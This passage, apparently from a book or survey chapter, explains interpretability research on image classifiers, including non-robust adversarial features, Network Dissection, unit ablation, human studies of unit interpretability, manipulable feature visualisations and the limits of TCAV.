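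Unlike fingers and elephant skin, the features that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues studied in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) are invisible to people. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but in a way that makes a network give the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the alterations often change something that helps to predict the class, whereas many researchers had regarded such errors as a malfunction.

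They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \; y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

Suppose two features both average $+1$ for dogs and $-1$ for cats, and the permitted change can shift the first by 0.2 and the second by 3. In the worst case, the first still averages 0.8 for dogs, but the second averages $-2$ and so indicates a cat. The two are equally useful on unaltered photographs, so nothing in ordinary training favors the first.

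To separate the two kinds of features, Ilyas and colleagues started with a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means it was trained on images altered to make it misclassify them. For each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, they picked another training picture at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations in the network's last layer as the first picture. They gave the adjusted picture the first picture's label. It should then contain the features this network used and little else that predicts the label. They made a non-robust set in the same way, using an ordinarily trained network. They then trained new networks on each set by ordinary training and tested them on the original test images.

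| Training images | Training method | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Accuracy under a small attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Original | adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Robust set | ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Non-robust set | ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% |

Pictures in the non-robust set tend to look like the random starting picture, so most of the labels seem wrong to a person. A network trained on them was still right 87.7% of the time.

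In a stricter experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture imperceptibly so that an ordinary network classified it as the next class in the list, then changed the label to match. A picture that still clearly showed a bird now had the label "cat", so a network that relied on visible features would learn the wrong labels. A new network trained on these pictures nevertheless classified 43.7% of unaltered test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%, and gave the shifted label for only 16.2%. When the new classes were chosen at random instead, accuracy was 63.3%. On a nine-class set of ImageNet animals, accuracy was 64.4% with shifted labels and 87.9% with random ones.

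The network could hardly have learned to recognise real cats from the visible content of bird pictures. It must have learned from the faint alterations, which must resemble something in real photographs of cats. A feature can therefore be useful to a classifier even if people cannot see it.

### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the work. Two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the relabelling results, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019).

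Goh suspected that the alterations also contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) he trained a simple classifier on robust features alone. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the set with random labels, so part of that result has a less surprising explanation. On the set with shifted labels it reached 6.8%, worse than guessing. The original team answered that they had designed the shifted set to address this problem, and Goh agreed that its result was better supported.

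Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for alterations that fooled one network while ten others still gave the right answer. A new network trained on the altered, relabelled pictures got 2.8% of real test images right and gave the shifted label for 70.8%. Such alterations contain no useful information about the class. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds and calls Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs".

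Nakkiran's replication also qualifies the idea that networks prefer the invisible features. When he limited the total size of the alteration, the new network gave the true label more often than the shifted one, 33.2% to 27.3%. When he instead limited the change to each pixel, it gave the shifted label more often, 40.4% to 23.7%. He also objects that the formal definition is empty, because for any robust feature there is a non-robust function that gives the same values on all real images. I find this objection convincing, but the relabelling experiment doesn't rely on the definition.

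Another commenter, Eric Wallace, showed that networks can also learn from a different network's ordinary mistakes, which suggests that the new network may have just been copying the old one. The team replied that copying passes the old network's features on to the new one. If a network labels a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green, a second network trained on that label learns to connect green with frogs. This helps it classify real pictures only because frogs often do appear against green.

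Later papers dispute what the invisible features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small pieces of meaningful parts, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, some of them may have a name, or something close to them may. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are useful for learning about images in general. *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarizes this objection as the view that they help only networks trained on labels. That would limit their importance elsewhere, but the classifiers discussed here are trained on labels. *Natural Jammers* also identifies unaltered test photographs on which adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' errors to non-robust features. Invisible features may therefore matter even when nobody is attacking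 the model.

### Features without names

Ilyas and colleagues infer that no explanation of a model that relies on such features can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Their experiments don't measure how much of an ordinary network's accuracy comes from these features. Adversarial training, which is one way to discourage a network from using them, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.3% to 90.8%. That drop doesn't show how much an ordinary network relies on them, because it might rely on them heavily even if it could be nearly as accurate without them.

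Concept-based explanations can handle BagNet's unexpected evidence more easily than non-robust features. Someone who looks at the tench patches can add "fingers" to the list of concepts, and can show the patch itself where no word exists. (Some concept models for birds use BagNet to limit how much of the photograph affects each concept score.) Showing non-robust features doesn't help, because they generally look like noise when isolated, as *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) explains. No list of human words, however long, can include a feature that no one can see. Completeness tests can estimate how much a list leaves out, but they can't supply names for the missing features.

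An invisible feature could also get the wrong name. If a faint pattern in the fur around a cat's whiskers helps to predict "cat", a probe trained to detect whiskers may detect that pattern instead. A grey patch over a bird's wing could expose the false "wing bar" score because the patch didn't cover the pattern on the head. A patch over the cat's whiskers wouldn't expose the error, because it would also hide the fur pattern, and the score would fall as it would if the model used whiskers.

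## Single units that respond to objects and parts

Brendel and Bethge noticed the fingers in the tench photographs by looking through the patches themselves, which would take far too long for every unit of a large network. Network Dissection, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, automates the work by comparing the places where a unit is active with the places where known objects, parts, materials and colours appear. It then names the unit after the closest match. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe the method in full in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied it to a scene classifier and then switched units off to see which ones the classifier needed.

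### Naming a unit by overlap

The scene classifier is VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene such as "ski resort" and "bedroom". It gets 53.3% of held-out photographs right, where guessing would get 0.27%. The last convolutional layer has 512 units, each with a 14-by-14 map. Bau and colleagues name a unit in five steps:

1. Run the network on a large set of photographs and enlarge the unit's maps to match them.
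2. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 1% of all positions in all the photographs, and count the unit as "on" at those positions.
3. Mark where each concept on a fixed list appears. The 2017 version used 1,197 concepts that people had labelled by hand. The 2020 version used 1,825, and a separate program marked them.
4. For each concept, divide the number of positions where the unit is on and the concept is present by the number where at least one of the two is true. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
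5. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest IoU, unless that is below 4%.

Suppose the photographs have 10,000 positions in total, so that the unit is on at 100 of them.

| Concept | Positions with the concept | Unit also on | Either one | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 150 | 50 | 200 | 25% |
| airplane wing | 40 | 25 | 115 | 22% |
| sky | 2,000 | 45 | 2,055 | 2% |

The unit gets the name "airplane". Nearly half of its positions fall on sky, but its score for sky is low because there is so much sky elsewhere. The fixed 1% also means that a concept filling more than a quarter of all positions can never reach 4%, however closely the unit tracks it.

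Simpler scores have worse problems. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a unit that responds to pets and test it on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It is active for the first three, which are all both pets and animals, so a score based only on the pictures that activate the unit can't distinguish "pet" from "animal". A score based only on the pictures of dogs can't distinguish "dog" from "pet", because every dog activates the unit. IoU gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. Of the 18 measures they tested, IoU was one of only five that reliably penalised names that were too narrow or too broad.

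The human check in the 2017 study has this weakness, since the raters saw only the patches that activated a unit most. Even so, only 71% of their votes accepted the automatic names for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, compared with 91% for names that other people had written. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

### Detectors for objects that nobody labelled

In the last convolutional layer of the scene classifier, units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These are counts of distinct concepts, and several units can match the same one, as happened with "airplane" and "head". The 22 parts are less impressive than the count suggests, because most of the part labels on the list are the top, bottom, left or right half of some object.

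The network developed airplane units even though its training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane". One of them, unit 150, had an IoU of 9.0%. If the unit's region and the airplanes covered equal areas, only about a sixth of each would overlap. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the program that marked the airplanes, which averages an IoU of only 23.4% on objects when compared with human labels. The unit is better at indicating whether an airplane is present than where it is. On ImageNet pictures, which the network had never seen, a cut-off on the unit's highest activation separated airplanes from other classes with 85.6% accuracy, averaged over the two groups.

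With more than a thousand concepts to choose from, almost any pattern of activity might match something. Zhou and colleagues tested this by mixing units together. If two units have activations $a$ and $b$, one can replace them with

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt 2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a-b}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Later layers can recover $a$ and $b$ exactly, so no information is lost, but each new number combines both. When the researchers randomly mixed all 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer in this way, the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. After they retrained the later layers, accuracy was 51.7% with the mixed units, compared with 51.9% with the original ones.

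The original matches therefore did not arise by chance from having a long list of concepts to match against. The experiment also bears on whether accurate classifiers can be interpretable, because it produces two equally accurate networks, one with far more readable units than the other.

### Switching units off

A unit can match "bed" without the classifier using it. Ari Morcos and colleagues raised this doubt in 2018 when they found that units responding mainly to one class were no more important to overall accuracy than other units. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed the finding but argued that the overall average hides the damage to individual classes. When they switched off a single "bed" unit in AlexNet, accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23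 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Each class makes up 1/365 of the test, so even the loss on youth hostels lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points.

The worst of 365 changes will tend to look large by chance, so comparison with a baseline matters. Zhou and colleagues also switched off random mixtures of units, which harmed the worst-affected classes less than switching off single units did.

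In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues switched off each of VGG-16's 512 last-layer units in turn and ranked them by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a particular class in the training photographs. They then removed groups of units and measured the effect on held-out photographs. The four most important units for "ski resort" were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree.

| Units switched off | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Naming all 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
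|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the top 20 units for ski resorts left the network barely able to distinguish ski resorts from other scenes, but its overall accuracy was almost unchanged. With only those 20 units left, it still recognised most ski resorts but classified scenes very poorly overall. The pattern held for the other classes. Removing the top 20 units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by an average of only 3.6 percentage points.

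This is good evidence that the classifier uses these units and relies on different ones for different scenes. It is weaker evidence that the classifier needs only 20 units to recognise a ski resort, because few of the other scenes contain snow, which makes the two-way test fairly easy. Telling a ski resort from a snowy mountain might take many of the remaining 492 units.

### What a unit's name leaves out

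The ablations show that a unit matters, but its name still comes from the overlap scores. Switching off the "snow" unit also removes anything else it encodes, the same problem that misled the researcher with the "wing bar" direction.

One of the 2020 experiments suggests that the units' names are incomplete. Bau and colleagues made an adversarial example from a photograph of a ski resort, which the network then classified as a bedroom. Activity fell in the snow, mountain, house and tree units and rose in the bed, head and sofa units at places where the photograph showed no such things. They present this as an explanation of how the attack works, and it is helpful. But the snow was still plainly visible, so the "snow" unit must also respond to something else, possibly the kind of faint pattern that Ilyas and colleagues used to train their networks. To show that the snow itself matters, researchers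 would need to cover it up in the photographs.

Some units also respond to more than one kind of object. In GoogLeNet, Zhou and colleagues found a unit that responded to horses and dogs, and another that responded to white ellipsoids and jets. Network Dissection gives each unit only one label, which leaves out the second kind of object. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations using a large learned dictionary, are meant to separate such mixtures. The label can also change with the activation threshold. A unit for paintings and a unit for horses both got the label "brown" when the researchers lowered the threshold to include weaker activations.

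A unit can score badly just because the list has no label for what it detects. Zhou and colleagues mention "the corner of a room", which had no label, and the leg of a wooden stool, which is so much smaller than a chair that a unit detecting it would get a low score for "chair". The method also misses concepts that several units represent jointly. So the number of matched concepts probably understates how many units people could make sense of. However, some of the names the method assigns are wrong, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found that some depend on which collection of labelled pictures is used.

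### Do more accurate networks have clearer units?

The 2017 study gave some evidence that more accurate networks are more interpretable. Units in ResNet's last convolutional layer matched the most distinct concepts, followed by those in DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of the five. But this count favours networks with many units, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, and VGG ranked first when they divided the count by the number of units. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, also raised AlexNet's accuracy slightly, from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but made its units much less interpretable.

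*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports a conjecture by Olah, a researcher known for visualizing what units respond to, about how ease of understanding changes as models become more powerful. In this account, very simple models such as linear regression are easy to understand. Slightly stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the right concepts and use confused substitutes. Models then become easier to understand as they learn crisper concepts. Olah's example was that InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet) is clearer than AlexNet. Past roughly human-level performance, ease of understanding would fall and not recover, because the concepts would stay crisp but become alien to people.

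Olah later warned against taking the curve too seriously, saying he had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition. He still thought that models sometimes become harder to understand and then easier. For example, a digit classifier with one hidden layer is much harder to read than one with none, but AlexNet is easier to read again. He had not studied this systematically, and he listed other possible causes of the pattern. Overfitting might make features less clear, larger networks might pack fewer concepts into each unit, or the pattern might be specific to the vision models he had looked at.

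In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could predict what activates a unit. Each participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new pictures activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The study covered 767 units from nine networks and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

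Accuracy on ImageNet varied from about 60% to 85% across the nine networks. When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, with no sign that they did better with more accurate ones. No network beat GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, on this task. Training on 400 million pictures instead of about one million did not help either.

The 80% score was for new pictures from the very extremes of each unit's activity. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two of the networks with slightly less extreme pictures, from the 99th percentile, performance fell sharply. People had learned what a unit's strongest examples looked like without learning how it responds to most strong examples.

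These results are evidence against a continuing rise in Olah's curve. They don't test the earlier dip, because all nine networks are at least as advanced as GoogLeNet.

### From 767 units to 70 million

Testing people is expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced them with a program that estimates how alike two pictures look. The program calculates how much more each of the two new pictures resembles the strongly activating examples than the weakly activating ones, and chooses the picture with the larger difference. Its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.80 for single units and 0.98 for the averages of whole networks. Among units that nobody had tested yet, it also correctly predicted which ones people would find easy or hard.

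They ran it on more than 70 million units from 835 networks. GoogLeNet came first again. This time more accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5, though the averages only ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. Most of the difference came from some networks having many more units that were nearly impossible to interpret. The clearest units were about equally clear in every network.

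Zimmermann and colleagues also followed one ResNet-50 through training. Its interpretability score rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then gradually fell as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, training that makes a network more accurate also makes some of its units harder to interpret, but this is still a guess.

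Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that participants in the two-choice task can sometimes choose correctly without knowing what the unit responds to, by ruling out the picture that resembles the weakly activating examples. To measure this, they replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about what it responds to. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

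In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Subtracting each network's own baseline reverses the order, leaving the transformer 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above. But if the gain is measured as a share of the room left above each baseline, the two networks tie at about 57%. Under either correction, small differences between networks on this task mean little. The automated score uses the same weakly activating examples, so it may have the same problem.

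Colin and colleagues designed tasks that people can't solve by elimination. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected a feature to be active, and in another they described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, features from a transformer trained on labelled pictures scored 86. Features from four general-purpose models of similar size, trained on captions or on pictures alone, scored between 71 and 80, even though those models are more accurate on ImageNet.

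They conclude that interpretability is unrelated to accuracy, but six models are too few to show this. The correlation between the clicking score and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, and with six models it would have to be above about 0.8 or below about −0.8 to be statistically significant. The clicking score correlated much more strongly, at 0.91, with how compact a feature's active region is. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored 79.6 and is also among the most capable of the six, so better training might avoid some of the loss of interpretability. People's confidence was a poor guide to the clicking score, since they were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which scored lowest.

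### Artificial pictures of what a unit responds to

Many of Olah's pictures are feature visualisations. To make one, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a unit's activation. Feathers or eyes can cover the whole resulting image. In the 2023 study, these pictures helped people less than photographs did for every network. In the slightly harder version of the task, people who relied on them did little better than chance.

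Feature visualisations can also be completely wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a few extra units to GoogLeNet, including one that detects whether the input is a photograph or an artificial picture. The altered network passes on the signal of, for example, a feather unit for photographs and a donut unit for artificial pictures. The visualisation therefore shows donuts, although the unit responds to feathers in every real photograph. The same method made visualisations show the *Mona Lisa*. Applying it to the entire last layer reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could use this method to hide from an inspector what its model does.

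Few networks are deliberately altered to produce misleading visualisations, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary GoogLeNet. They compared the activations produced by a visualisation of a class with those produced by photographs of the class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, these activations were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of unrelated classes, and they became more similar only near the end. So the network recognises the class in a visualisation through largely different processing from what it uses for the photographs that the visualisation is meant to explain. They checked only last-layer visualisations in this one network.

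The mathematical objection is more general. A visualisation approximates the input at which a unit's activation is highest, and a second one can show where it is lowest. Suppose the activation runs from 0 to 1. Two units could have the same two visualisations even if one is close to 1 for almost every other picture and the other is close to 0. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the two visualisations guarantees a better prediction of a unit's activation than always answering 0.5. Someone who already knows enough about the unit can do better, but the necessary assumptions are very strong.

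They recommend using visualisations alongside real photographs to form hypotheses about what a unit responds to, then testing those hypotheses in some other way. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) has since made visualisations easier to recognise by matching their feature statistics to those of real images. But even a perfectly natural picture of an airplane would show only one thing that strongly activates the unit, and the unit might respond just as strongly to a white ellipsoid.

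## Stripes and zebras: testing a concept that a person chooses

Network Dissection can find stripes in a network only if a single unit responds to them. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) instead starts with a person's examples of the concept. Given pictures of stripes, it estimates whether making the activations "more striped" would raise the network's score for "zebra". Kim and colleagues designed it for people with little knowledge of machine learning.

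### From example pictures to a score

The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is flat, and the arrow at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector, or concept direction. The classifier is an ordinary probe, but TCAV goes on to use the direction that the probe found. (Some later classifiers make such directions part of the model itself.)

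For a photograph $x$, let $f(x)$ be the activations at the chosen layer, $h_k$ the rest of the network's calculation of the score for class $k$, and $v$ the concept direction, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept is

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v .$$

The gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists how fast the class score rises as each activation increases. Multiplying it by $v$, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the score's rate of change in the striped direction. If the result is positive, a tiny step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for that photograph. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive result.

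Suppose a layer has only two activations, the concept direction is (0.6, 0.8) and there are four zebra photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 | yes |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 | yes |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | no |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score would be the same if every gradient were a thousand times smaller and stripes made almost no difference to the prediction, or if the third sensitivity were −50 and stripes lowered the zebra score on average. Kim and colleagues note that one could also use the sizes of the sensitivities, but they chose the share that are positive because it is easy to interpret.

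### Testing against random pictures

The linear classifier will find a direction even if the "concept" pictures are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train it many times, typically 500, each time with a new set of random pictures for comparison. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, use a slightly different test. They train a second group of directions to separate one set of random pictures from another, and check whether the concept's average score differs from the average for these random directions. The random directions' average is often, but not always, close to 0.5. They also avoid layers followed only by linear steps, because the gradient there is the same for every photograph, so a single direction always scores exactly 0 or 1.

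Neither test measures how much a concept matters, since with 500 runs even an average score of 0.52 could be statistically significant. The tests can reject a meaningless direction, but they can't detect one that represents something other than its label, because all the runs share the same concept pictures. If most of the striped things in those pictures stand on grass, every run may learn a direction that mixes stripes with grass, and the scores will still agree with each other.

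### Zebras, captions and eye disease

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and a successor, Inception V3. For zebras, "striped" was the most important texture wherever the directions passed the significance test. The test was needed because "dotted" had also scored high for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet. Many of the directions came from comparing one texture with the others instead of with random pictures, so they show only that stripes matter more than dots.

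Other results were also plausible. The networks were sensitive to red when classifying fire engines and to arms when classifying dumbbells. Kim and colleagues defined the arms concept with only 30 pictures from an image search. The networks were also sensitive to "female" when classifying aprons, although the training labels did not include gender.

Nobody knew in advance what these networks relied on, so Kim and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, varying how often a random word replaced the correct caption. When tested on photographs without captions, the networks still recognised cabs well, so they had relied mainly on the picture for that class. For cucumbers, some had relied on the caption and others on the picture. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely followed this pattern.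 When 50 online workers judged from heatmaps which of the two mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, close to chance.

This is the best evidence for TCAV, because the researchers had an independent measure of what each network used. But a printed word and a photograph of a cucumber are very different, and a method that distinguishes them may still confuse a wing bar with a head pattern.

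In the medical case, a network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). At level 4, TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors look for and low for an irrelevant one. At level 1, the score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe level. This is consistent with the network's errors, since it often graded level 1 as level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. The score suggests that the aneurysms caused the errors, but confirming this would require testing the network on images with the aneurysms edited out.

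### Layers that contradict each other

A concept direction belongs to one layer, which the analyst has to choose. Nicolson and colleagues tested how much the choice matters using Elements, a collection of images of coloured, textured shapes. They generated the images themselves, so they knew which concepts defined each class. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although the probes for shapes were more than 93% accurate at both. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes raised the scores for tigers and leopards near the end of the network but seemed not to matter in earlier layers.

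They measured agreement on a scale from 0, where the layers split evenly between positive and negative influence, to 1, where all of them agree. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of 6 ImageNet classes and 16 concepts. Most results were fairly consistent, but 14% of the ImageNet combinations scored 0.5 or less, which means at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

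The disagreement has a mathematical cause. Let $u$ be a direction in an earlier layer, $v$ a direction in a later one, and $g$ the calculation between them. The two directions have the same effect on every picture only if

$$g(a + u) = g(a) + v$$

for all activations $a$. Most networks contain steps that set negative values to zero, and these break the equation. Adding 1 to an activation of 3 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the output at zero, so no single $v$ fits both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the equation can hold only if $g$ is linear apart from a part that repeats exactly with each step of $u$, which a trained network is unlikely to satisfy.

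They suspect that directions in different layers represent different aspects of a concept. If so, two contradictory scores could both be correct, but the analyst who asked about stripes would still have no clear answer.

### Directions that mix concepts

Kim and colleagues found an early sign that a direction can capture more than the concept it is named after. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because chief executives wear suits.

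Nicolson and colleagues studied the problem with three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and the directions for "red" and "triangle" were not positively related. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the two directions moved closer together. In the third, red and triangles always occurred together, and the directions were almost identical. Because no object could have two colours, the "red" direction also pointed away from "blue" and "green", so it partly meant "not blue" and "not green".

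In the second version, "red" scored high for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. The network made no errors on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use colour. This conclusion is uncertain because every red striped object in this version is a triangle, so the network could use red as evidence for red triangles and recognise the others by shape. The TCAV score can't settle the question, but images of red striped squares would help.

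TCAV would give a misleading result for the hypothetical bird model in the same way. The model's "wing bar" direction actually represents the head pattern, so wing bars would get a TCAV score near 1 in every run.

Position can also become part of a concept. If the example pictures all have stripes on the left, the direction represents "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues used this to test whether a network is sensitive to where a concept appears. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the concept "stripes on the left" scored high, while "stripes on the right" often scored no differently from random directions.

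Nicolson and colleagues' most worrying example is a network that detects melanoma. The probes for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate when the comparison pictures were random. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the comparison pictures were ones doctors had marked as lacking the concept, but concepts with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, then had the most similar directions. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of comparison pictures could produce meaningful TCAV scores. Yet an analyst who looked only at the scores would probably have believed them, because many agreed across layers and matched medical expectations, with irregular features scoring high for malignant lesions.

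### Which pictures define the concept

A TCAV result depends on the example pictures as well as on the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues used two collections of labelled pictures to learn directions for 32 concepts in a scene classifier, one direction per concept from each collection. Both directions identified the concept well, but the average cosine similarity between them was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The researchers suspect that differences between the collections caused this. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the pictures in one collection and 0.5% in the other.

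The choice of example pictures also affects simpler methods. When Ramaswamy and colleagues predicted the classifier's output directly from concept labels, the main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection of pictures, and plaything and road with the other. They recommend using example pictures similar to those the network was trained on.

The pictures without the concept matter too, and how to choose them is much less obvious. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, point out that this rather arbitrary choice can strongly affect the direction, and show that manipulating the direction can push TCAV scores towards 0 or 1. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, made small changes to the concept pictures instead. Without altering the network, these changes could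 make stripes seem unimportant for zebras, or corgis seem important for honeycombs. Changes designed for one network also worked to some extent on others. An auditor should therefore be wary of concept pictures supplied by the company under audit.

### Concepts that are harder than the classes

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network first recognises the fixtures and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubted this because many concepts were harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. They measured how well a model ranked pictures with a label above pictures without it, adjusting for how common the label was. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For the Caltech birds, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, higher than all five of the main concepts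 in one method's explanation of them, which ranged from 39.9% for toilets to 9.6% for screen doors.

The comparison somewhat favours the scene classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while each concept got only a linear classifier on top of a network trained for something else. However, results were similar with features from a network trained on scenes. If a network can't reliably detect shower fittings, it is hard to see how it could depend on them to recognise bathrooms. A high importance score for shower fittings more likely reflects something that appears alongside them.

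Some concepts are also hard for people to recognize. Some of the 125 participants in the same study saw a photograph and a list of concepts, marked the concepts they could see in the photograph, and then predicted which of four classes the model had chosen.

| Concepts listed | Concepts present that people found | Median time per picture | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
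| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |

When participants could choose how many concepts an explanation should contain, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32. Existing methods use hundreds, or more than a thousand. The recommended limit is based mostly on these preferences, since longer lists took more time but hardly affected how well people predicted the model's output. An engineer looking for a fault might accept a much longer list.

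### Cues that nobody suspects

An analyst can use TCAV to test a concept, such as stripes, only after thinking of it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when a network relies on something that the analyst hasn't thought of. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs after adding a false cue to one class, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and checked that more than 85% of those pictures switched to the class with the cue.

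TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but was less effective at detecting the blur. When the researchers acted as if they didn't know the cue and compared explanations of faulty and normal networks on ordinary pictures, neither TCAV nor the other methods reliably revealed the fault.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants who had not been warned about possible false cues missed the problem whichever explanation they saw. Only TCAV helped those who had been warned, and only when the cue was visible. TCAV therefore did better than heatmaps, but only at confirming a suspicion people already had.

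*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown cues. But the main difficulty with TCAV remains, because it can't identify a hospital tag as a cue unless someone supplies pictures of hospital tags.

### Proposed repairs

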